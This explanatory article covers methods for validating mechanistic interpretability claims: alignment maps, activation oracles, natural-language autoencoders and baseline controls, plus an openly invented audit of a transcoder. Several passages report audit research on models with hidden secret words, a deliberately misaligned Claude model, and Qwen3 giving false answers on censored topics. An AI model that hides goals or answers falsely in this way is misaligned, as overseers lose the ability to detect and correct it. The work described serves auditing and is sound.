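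The last condition also excludes untrained networks, so Sutter and colleagues tested those experimentally. Their flexible maps were reversible neural networks, which they made more complex by adding layers or widening them. The first task was to decide whether the vectors in two pairs are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. On a small trained network, linear maps matched the expected algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would suggest that the intermediate results become harder to find there. A ten-layer map did almost perfectly on all three layers of the network, so the apparent location depended on the map. On an untrained network, the most complex map exceeded 80% accuracy in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

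The second task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the results by type of map were:

| Map | Untrained model | Fully trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Low | Close to perfect |
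| One or two layers | Imperfect | Perfect |
| Four layers | Near-perfect, with a dip early in training | Near-perfect |
| Eight layers | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |

Pythia began to learn the task only at around step 3,000 of training. Flexible maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size tested. They also aligned the algorithm with two smaller models that never learned the task, although less well after training than before.

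Flexible maps do not always succeed in practice. Every map scored about 50% on one candidate algorithm for the vector task, which copies the first vector and then computes the answer in one step. Further experiments suggest that the maps were too small, because the activations seem to contain the vector.

The linear map's score rose along with the model's own accuracy, which makes it the more believable guide here. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring it. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself, as a probe with spare capacity can.

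### Test the map on names it has not seen

The flexible maps worked on new sentences, but those sentences reused names from the maps' training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, test accuracy was low. A map that had found the variable for name order should work with any names, whereas one that had learned which activation makes the network output "Juana" would have no such activation for an unfamiliar name.

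Sutter and colleagues therefore propose making generalisation central to judging alignments. The test set should differ from the training set in whatever the map could have memorised. A map may fail such a test because it saw too few names to learn a general rule, so failure isn't conclusive. Passing makes memorisation unlikely, but other algorithms may still fit equally well.

### Can a linear map create a pathway?

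Swapping activations along a single direction can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes an "interpretability illusion" in which the swap activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

A three-neuron network illustrates this. For an input x, the neurons hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, so x reaches the output through the third neuron. The first neuron also tracks x but doesn't affect the output. The second can affect the output, but it is zero for every input. Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and we swap in the source's value along the direction that weights the first two neurons equally. Each of those neurons rises by half the difference between the inputs, which changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source's output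 even though the swap leaves the third neuron unchanged.

To detect this, Makelov and colleagues split a direction into the part that can affect later layers and the part that can't. In the example, the part that can is the second neuron, and swapping it alone does nothing because it is zero in both runs. They found similar cases in GPT-2, including one on the task with two names.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this definition also applies to explanations that researchers would want to keep, and that the cases found in practice were artifacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection has merit because a direction that really carries a variable can include a part that the next layer ignores, so finding such a part proves little. But the three-neuron example still shows that a perfect swap can lead researchers to misidentify the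 route.

The dispute is partly about what the researcher wants to claim. The swap is good evidence that someone can control the output along this direction. To claim that the network normally uses this direction, the researcher should also report the effect of the readable part alone and check whether the altered activations resemble real ones. In the example, (3, 2, 1) could never occur, because the second neuron is zero for every input.

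### Ask a model that sees only the text

A language-model explainer has its own knowledge of the world, and the activation it receives often contains enough information to recover the input text. It may therefore answer a question about the studied model correctly without reporting anything that model computed. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests Patchscopes and latent interpretation tuning (LIT) for this problem. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt for an explainer with no special training, while LIT trains the explainer on questions and answers about activations.

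In their first experiment, the studied model and the explainer started as copies of the same model. The questions asked for facts about something in the input, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The *no-access baseline* was an ordinary copy that received the input text and the question, but no activations. Average accuracy over six kinds of fact was:

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | No access |
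|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

LIT beat the baseline on some facts, such as athletes' sports, where it scored 0.84 for Llama and the baseline scored 0.76. But on average, access to the activations gave no advantage.

Unlike the explainers, the baseline had the exact text, so Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations at one layer, then gave an ordinary Llama the reconstruction and the question. This method also averaged 0.64 accuracy. The activations evidently contain enough of the text to answer these questions. A high score on this benchmark therefore can't rule out that LIT works by recovering the text, though this result doesn't prove it does.

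### Give the two models different knowledge

A better test uses facts that only one of the two models knows. Li and colleagues trained the models under study on biographies of invented people, then asked the explainers for details such as each person's country and favourite food. In the first version, the facts fit common associations with each person's name. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the no-access baseline. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and LIT's score fell to 3% and the baseline's to 2%. Given activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, the explainer matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, so it seems to have been guessing from the names.

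In the third version, both the people and the facts were fantasy inventions. The studied model had learned them, but both explainers scored zero on every question. This result is less informative, because an explainer may be unable to produce an invented word even if the activation contains information about it.

Li and colleagues then trained the explainer on fantasy biographies too. When both models knew the facts, LIT averaged 24% over the six attributes and Patchscopes averaged 35%. The averages were no lower when only the explainer knew the facts (27% and 37%).

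A faithful explainer can score above zero even when the studied model lacks the relevant knowledge, although Li and colleagues say it should not. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so an explainer that guesses from the list would get at least 10% right on average. Patchscopes also has more chances to be right, because it gives one answer for each layer of the explainer and any of them may count. But guessing doesn't explain why the scores failed to fall between the two conditions, as they should have.

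### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) trained explainers, called oracles, on about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the text before or after an activation. They tested the oracles on their own version of the shuffled biographies, with only the person's name in the prompt. Accuracy for open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with all the training data. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles were not trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, so some of the information in their answers probably came from what the studied model had learned.

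They also argue that the low scores don't necessarily mean the oracles are bad at reading activations. The studied models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so their activations may not encode the facts robustly.

The results are weaker when the oracle has to distinguish two states in which the model writes the same words. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from a model's reasoning about problems that either included or lacked a necessary measurement. For 53 of the phrases, the oracle gave the same classification to the activations from both situations. But the activations at those phrases may not have encoded whether the measurement was missing, and a probe trained on them would help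 settle this.

A second experiment removed the activations altogether. Qwen3 models have learned facts about subjects that the Chinese government censors, but often refuse to discuss them or give false answers. An oracle trained from Qwen3 stated the censored facts when given the studied model's activations, and did so even more readily without them. Training had apparently loosened the oracle's own censorship, so its answers may not show what the studied model was withholding.

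Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that some negative results reflect poor scoring. Oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On a task about detecting flattery, an oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, but its relative preference for "Yes" over "No" ranked the cases with an AUROC of 0.83. Accuracy can therefore understate what an oracle detects, but this can't explain every failure, since Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUROCs of only 0.60 and 0.55 on two related tests.

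Bauer and colleagues also improved the training questions by having a language model split a chain of reasoning in two and ask about the second half in a way that was hard to answer from the text of the first. To reduce invented answers, they recommend asking the oracle ten times and keeping only answers that at least eight samples agree on. In a test with secret words, this kept 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of the kept answers were right. But agreement doesn't show where an answer came from. Jakkli and colleagues' oracle gave "10" and "12" for arithmetic problems with quite different solutions, and resampling wouldn't filter out a tendency like that.

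### Natural-language autoencoders

A natural-language autoencoder isn't asked a question, so it has no cue to build an answer around. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as an advantage over oracles. But the text it produces only has to help the autoencoder's second half rebuild the activation, so it need not be true.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much the first round of training matters. Normally, the explainer starts by imitating Claude's descriptions of the text. In an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, Claude wrote false descriptions instead. The autoencoder trained first on false descriptions explained almost the same share of the variance as the normal one (0.68 compared with 0.70). But only 0.7% of its claims about the text were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal autoencoder, which training had lowered from 21%.

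Training did remove useless additions. When Claude ended every description with a call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space without helping to rebuild the activation. The false descriptions probably survived because they still contained useful information. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached 0.67.

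*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes identifying an activation from describing it truthfully. In 320 comparisons, a scoring model always scored the true account of an activation higher than an account of a different activation. When the alternative was a fluent account with one, two or four claims falsified, the true account scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time. An explanation can therefore be specific to its activation and still get details wrong.

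One proposed defence is to change how the explainer is trained. The usual loss rewards a description only for predicting one best activation, so it can't distinguish two descriptions whose compatible activations have the same average but a different spread. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the explainer with a model of all the activations compatible with its text. On three model families, this kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of false claims.

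Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also check explanations by editing them. One explanation indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 represented even numbers as rewarded, although the user had asked for an odd one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. Claude then gave more odd numbers than it did after a change in a random direction. This supports the explanation, but the direction came from the autoencoder's second half, which might produce a similar one for any text about rewards. Making the same edit to an explanation of an unrelated activation would test this.

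Their audit of a deliberately misaligned Claude model has a similar gap. The explainer named a fictitious Oxford study that had shaped the model's behaviour, although the study did not appear in the autoencoder's training text. But the explainer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained the study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think training drew out this latent knowledge. A researcher could test whether the activations were needed by running the same explainer on activations from an ordinary Claude model given the same prompts.

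### Keep the text and replace the model

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained three versions of each of four open models, each version to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They then used explainers trained only on the original models. At positions where all three versions had received the same text, the explanations named the version's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and one of the other versions' words at most 2.8% of the time.

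Recovering the text and the explainer's own knowledge can't explain this difference, because both were the same for all three versions of the studied model. The result applies to models with a single, strongly trained secret, and ordinary training may leave fainter traces.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to a tool that ranks candidate concepts. It keeps the candidates fixed and swaps the activation to see whether the ranking changes.

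### Count only what is lost

These comparisons all follow one rule. Run the tool normally, run it again with the studied model's contribution removed or replaced, and credit the model only with

score with the studied model − best score without its contribution.

If an alignment map scores 98% on a trained network and a copy of the map retrained on a random network scores 97%, at most one percentage point is evidence about training. What to substitute for the trained network in this comparison depends on the tool and the rival explanation.

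| Tool | Comparison | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment map | Retrain the same kind of map on a random network | The map computes the answer itself |
| Alignment map | Test on names or values absent from the map's training data | The map has memorised which activation gives which output |
| Explainer | Ask the same question with no activation, or with an average one | The answer is a habit or comes from the explainer's own knowledge |
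| Explainer | Give an ordinary model the text and the question | The text is enough to answer |
| Explainer | Keep the text and use activations from a differently trained copy | The answer doesn't depend on what the studied model learned |

For an explainer, the last comparison is the most informative because it changes the least. Removing the activation altogether may confuse an explainer that always received one in training, which would exaggerate the loss. The text-only comparison can understate what an explainer reads from the activation, because there is no loss if the text reveals the same fact. A loss of zero therefore means that the test found no evidence of reading, and a test with harder questions might find some.

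The tool also has to be able to detect real differences. Jakkli and colleagues added a "pirate" direction to a model's activations, too weakly to change its text noticeably, and the oracle detected it while a model that saw only the text did not. Researchers can plant a difference like this to test an explainer before they treat its failure to report a difference as evidence that there is none. Some explainers miss exactly what an auditor is looking for. *When activation oracles learn not to read* found that an oracle trained from a model with a hidden word very rarely recovers that model's word.

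## Carry one claim through all the checks and word the verdict

Suppose an analyst studies a language model that has ordinary MLPs without experts and answers 92% of two-digit additions correctly. The analyst trains a transcoder to imitate the MLP in layer 12. The transcoder has 16 experts and a router that uses the MLP's input to send each token to one expert. Expert 7 receives 80% of the digits in sums such as "36 + 59", and the analyst wants to claim that the language model has a separate arithmetic module. The model, the transcoder and all the results in this audit are invented.

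Real tools work similarly. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) replace an MLP with a layer in which a learned gate picks a few of up to 86,015 linear maps, or experts, for each token. They expect the experts to specialise because each trains only on the similar tokens the gate sends it. By that reasoning, an expert for sums could form even if the model has no module for them.

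### What the 80% leaves out

Digits in sums make up 2% of all tokens, and other digits, in dates, prices and phone numbers, make up 6%. Expert 7 receives 80% of the digits in sums, or 1.6% of all tokens, and 35% of the other digits, or 2.1%. The "arithmetic expert" therefore receives more digits from outside sums than from inside them.

A better score is the percentage of digits in sums sent to an expert, minus the percentage of other digits sent to it. The analyst calculates this for all 16 experts and keeps the highest value, which is 80 − 35 = 45 points for expert 7. The analyst also writes down a pass mark for each check before running it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends this so that a researcher can't quietly turn a failed claim into a weaker one that passes.

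### Checks on the transcoder

The trained parts are the router's matrix and every expert's encoder and decoder. The analyst also chose the layer, the number of experts and a load-balancing weight of 0.01, and noticed expert 7 only after looking at all 16. The loss rewards predicting the MLP's output accurately and using the experts equally. Digits make up 8% of the text, but an equal share is only 6.25% per expert, so the balancing penalty alone favors splitting digits across experts.

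The analyst retrains the transcoder with five new seeds. On half of the text, they match expert 7 to the expert in each new run whose tokens overlap most with expert 7's. They match on all tokens, because matching on sums alone would favour whichever expert looked most arithmetical. On the other half, the matched experts score 33 to 50 points, each the highest in its run. The claim can now be about transcoders trained this way rather than only expert 7.

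Next, the analyst replaces the router with 999 frozen random ones, adjusted to give the experts the same loads. These need no training, because a router reads only the studied model's activations. Their scores have a median of 14 and a maximum of 27, so the learned division is sharper than the geometry of the activations alone would produce. The analyst then trains new experts behind three of the random routers. These versions explain about 0.71 of the variance, compared with 0.74 for the original, so the transcoder can imitate the layer nearly as well with an arbitrary division.

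Changing the balancing weight has a larger effect:

| Balancing weight | Digits in sums sent to the top-scoring expert | Other digits sent to the same expert | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 92% | 5 |
| 0.003 | 84% | 44% | 40 |
| 0.01 (original) | 80% | 35% | 45 |
| 0.03 | 74% | 33% | 41 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 12% | 31 |

Without the penalty, a few experts receive nearly all the tokens and the digits stay together. With the penalty at 0.1, additions and multiplications go to different experts. The penalty explains why the router splits the digits at all, but not why it separates sums from everything else rather than odd digits from even ones. The analyst keeps the distinction but drops the claim that the digits form a single group, because the number of groups depends on the penalty.

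### Checks on the studied model

The analyst redraws all the model's weights at random and trains a transcoder on the result, and does this 20 times. The scores range from 4 to 19, all below 45, so the p-value is 1/21. So something the model learned contributes to the separation.

The routing need not reflect anything in layer 12's MLP, since the router reads the MLP's input. When the analyst redraws only the MLP's weights in five copies of the model and retrains the transcoders, they still score 35 to 44. The routing mostly reflects what earlier layers have computed, so it can't show that layer 12 contains an arithmetic module.

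With new data, the original transcoder scores 41 on an algebra textbook, but it sends only 12% of the number words in sums like "thirty-six plus fifty-nine" to expert 7. This narrows the claim further, to sums written in digits.

None of this shows that the model uses the distinction. To test that, the analyst leaves the transcoder aside and works with the model's own activations. They take the average activation entering layer 12's MLP for digits in sums, subtract the average for other digits, and treat the difference as a direction. Then they change the residual stream along this direction on new prompts:

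- Setting every digit to the same value along the direction lowers accuracy on additions from 92% to 64%. Random directions with a similar spread leave it at 90% or higher. Accuracy on questions about dates falls from 88% to 85%.
- The string "12/4" can be a date or a division. In prompts where it is a date, giving its digits the value typical of sums raises the rate at which the model continues with "3" from 4% to 39%. Random directions give 3% to 6%.

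With 1,000 prompts per condition, an accuracy of 64% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so sampling noise can't explain the fall on additions. The fall on dates is small enough that it could be noise.

The word "module" needs a different test, because it refers to parts of the model. On separate prompts, the analyst selects the 400 neurons in layer 12's MLP that matter most for additions, then sets them to their average values. Accuracy on additions falls from 92% to 70%, but accuracy on dates falls almost as much, from 88% to 69%. These neurons are not specific to arithmetic. The analyst could now write:

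"When the model does sums written in digits, it uses a learned difference between the layer-12 activations of digits in sums and those of other digits. Changing this difference changes the model's answers. We found no separate arithmetic module in this layer's MLP. We did not test other layers, other models or longer numbers."

The last sentence follows a template in *Criterion V5 — Scope Honesty*, a page on Mechanistic Validity's website of standards for interpretability claims. In their paper on borrowed routers, Bistras and Johnson similarly list semantic specialisation, causal control and faithful replacement among the things they have not shown.

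### A scale of permitted wordings

| Wording | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| "This tool separates these tokens" | Counts on held-out text, including where similar tokens go |
| "Tools trained this way separate these tokens" | The same result with new seeds and over a stated range of settings |
| "The activations distinguish them" | A probe or router that separates them on new text when the tokens themselves are the same |
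| "The model learned to distinguish them" | A higher score than the same analysis gives on random networks |
| "The model uses this distinction" | Interventions in the model that change its output as predicted, and more than matched controls do |
| "The model has a separate module for them" | Identified parts of the model that can do the task with little help from the rest, and whose removal harms little else |

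The wordings get stronger down the table, but a stronger wording doesn't always need all the evidence required for the weaker ones. "The activations distinguish them" needs no new seeds, because a router whose only input is the activations can't separate the tokens unless their activations differ. Seeds matter for claims about how the tool groups tokens.

The table omits the word "represents" because researchers use it for several of these claims. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe three common meanings: an internal state carries information, carries it in a usable form, or affects what the system does. They deny that the later meanings are more correct. Under the first meaning, a random network's activations also represent sums. The stricter definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires information,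 use and the possibility of misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the last requirement. The "12/4" test arguably shows that misrepresentation is possible, since the altered activations make the model treat a date as a division.

### Where published standards disagree

The closest published counterpart to this table is the ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual used by Joshi and colleagues. They place "is decodable from" on the association rung, "mediates" on the intervention rung and "computes" on the counterfactual rung, and ask researchers to weaken any claim whose verb is on a higher rung than the method.

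Their lists aren't always consistent. The codebook for their survey of published claims puts "encodes" on the third rung, but their checklist for researchers puts it on the first. The codebook also puts "the model uses X to do Y" on the third rung, although elsewhere they treat interventions, which are on the second rung, as the way to find out whether a model uses a concept. When seven language models applied the codebook to the same 186 claims, the share classed as overstated ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. A verb is therefore a weak guide unless the sentence also names the experiment, so the analyst adds to the verdict that changing the difference changes the answers.

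The two sources conflict more sharply over the word "necessary". Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* counts a component as necessary if removing it affects the behaviour more than removing a random set of the same size. Meeting this test helps move a claim from "proposed" to "causally suggestive", the second of five tiers. Joshi and colleagues list inferring "necessary" from a removal experiment as a common overstatement, because necessity concerns what would have happened on a particular input, and another pathway might have produced the same behaviour. The analyst can satisfy both by reporting the fall from 92% to 64% without using the word.

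The five tiers also follow a weakest-link rule, so strong evidence of one kind can't make up for a serious gap in another. The invented claim would be "causally suggestive", since nobody has shown that the distinction is sufficient for arithmetic. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2*, most published findings are at this level. Barez and colleagues evaluate faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability separately, without proposing a single ranking. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) grades four families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and finds that none meets all three. Grading whole families is too coarse for this audit, where one transcoder supports some sentences and not others.

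Lin and Liu ask analysts to disclose their assumptions rather than assign a grade. For example, the analyst would have to state the assumption that the "12/4" swap doesn't activate a pathway the model normally leaves unused, and test it by checking whether the altered activations resemble real ones. Lin and Liu support their proposal with a second audit, of 30 papers, in which two coders again found no section on such assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had such a section.

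*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for guidelines that the research community keeps revising, and warns that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. In its hypothetical audit, a study of a model that detects heart attacks passes checks on its data, baselines and reproducibility, but fails because it measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors compare the score for "urgent" with the score for "not urgent", several supposedly important components have no effect or a negative one.

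Lan and colleagues also built a checker that uses a language model to look for ten kinds of evidence in an explanation. Their sample explanation passes eight of the ten checks, failing those on seeds and how it breaks ties. The checker can detect whether a report mentions a control, but not whether the control worked. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) therefore asks for the code as well as the report, and checks whether the claims match the evidence, the results reproduce and the findings generalise.

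Sharkey and colleagues set a practical standard above all of these: an explanation should help with a real engineering task at least as well as other methods do. The analyst's verdict could be true and still fail to meet this standard, for example if ordinary fine-tuning corrected the model's arithmetic errors with fewer resources.

### The same start with a different verdict

Suppose the checks on the transcoder give the same results, but transcoders trained on the 20 random networks score 38 to 52. Twelve of them match or beat the original score of 45, so the p-value is 13/21, or about 0.62. These numbers are invented too, but they are plausible because even random attention mixes neighbouring tokens into a digit's activation, so a digit near "+" or "=" has a different activation from one in a date. A rule that only checks for these symbols within three tokens agrees with the router on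 91% of digits. In the studied model, removing the direction lowers accuracy on additions from 92% to 91%, the same drop as removing random directions.

The separation still recurs across seeds, but now the text, the architecture and the transcoder's loss are enough to explain it. The analyst could write, "Transcoders trained this way separate digits in sums from other digits, on random networks as well as on this model. We found no evidence that the model learned this distinction or uses it." It is still true that "the activations distinguish them", but saying so would mislead readers unless the analyst added that the same is true of random networks.

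Mechanistic Validity would call the claim "disconfirmed", a verdict that covers mechanisms shown to be artifacts of measurement. That verdict fits the inference from the routing but is too strong for the module itself. The model answers 92% of additions correctly, so it does arithmetic somehow, and the analyst tested only one direction at one layer.

### When retraining is too expensive

The full audit takes 37 further transcoders: five for the seeds, three for the random routers, four for the balancing weights and 25 for the redrawn networks. At the 480 million tokens that Oldfield and colleagues use for each layer, that is about 18 billion tokens. An analyst who can't afford this should do the checks in a different order:

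1. Use the existing routing records to calculate each expert's load and find out where similar tokens go.
2. Run the trained transcoder on new text, and see how well a rule based on nearby symbols predicts its routing.
3. Apply random routers to the saved activations.
4. Intervene in the studied model.
5. Train linear probes to tell digits in sums from other digits, on the studied model and on 20 random networks.
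6. Retrain the transcoder twice with new seeds, then once with a lower balancing weight and once with a higher one.

The first two checks would have exposed the weakness of the second case within about an hour. The intervention comes before any retraining because it only requires running the model, even though it supports one of the strongest wordings. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers a way to reduce the computation further by using confidence intervals that stay valid when the researcher looks at the results repeatedly and stops early.

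The probes replace the 20 transcoders trained on random networks. They can show that training the model made the distinction easier to decode, but not whether a transcoder would make the same division in an untrained model. If the intervention succeeds, an analyst who stops after the fifth check can still write that the model uses the distinction. The analyst should leave the experts out of the claim, because one training run can't show that another transcoder would group the tokens the same way.
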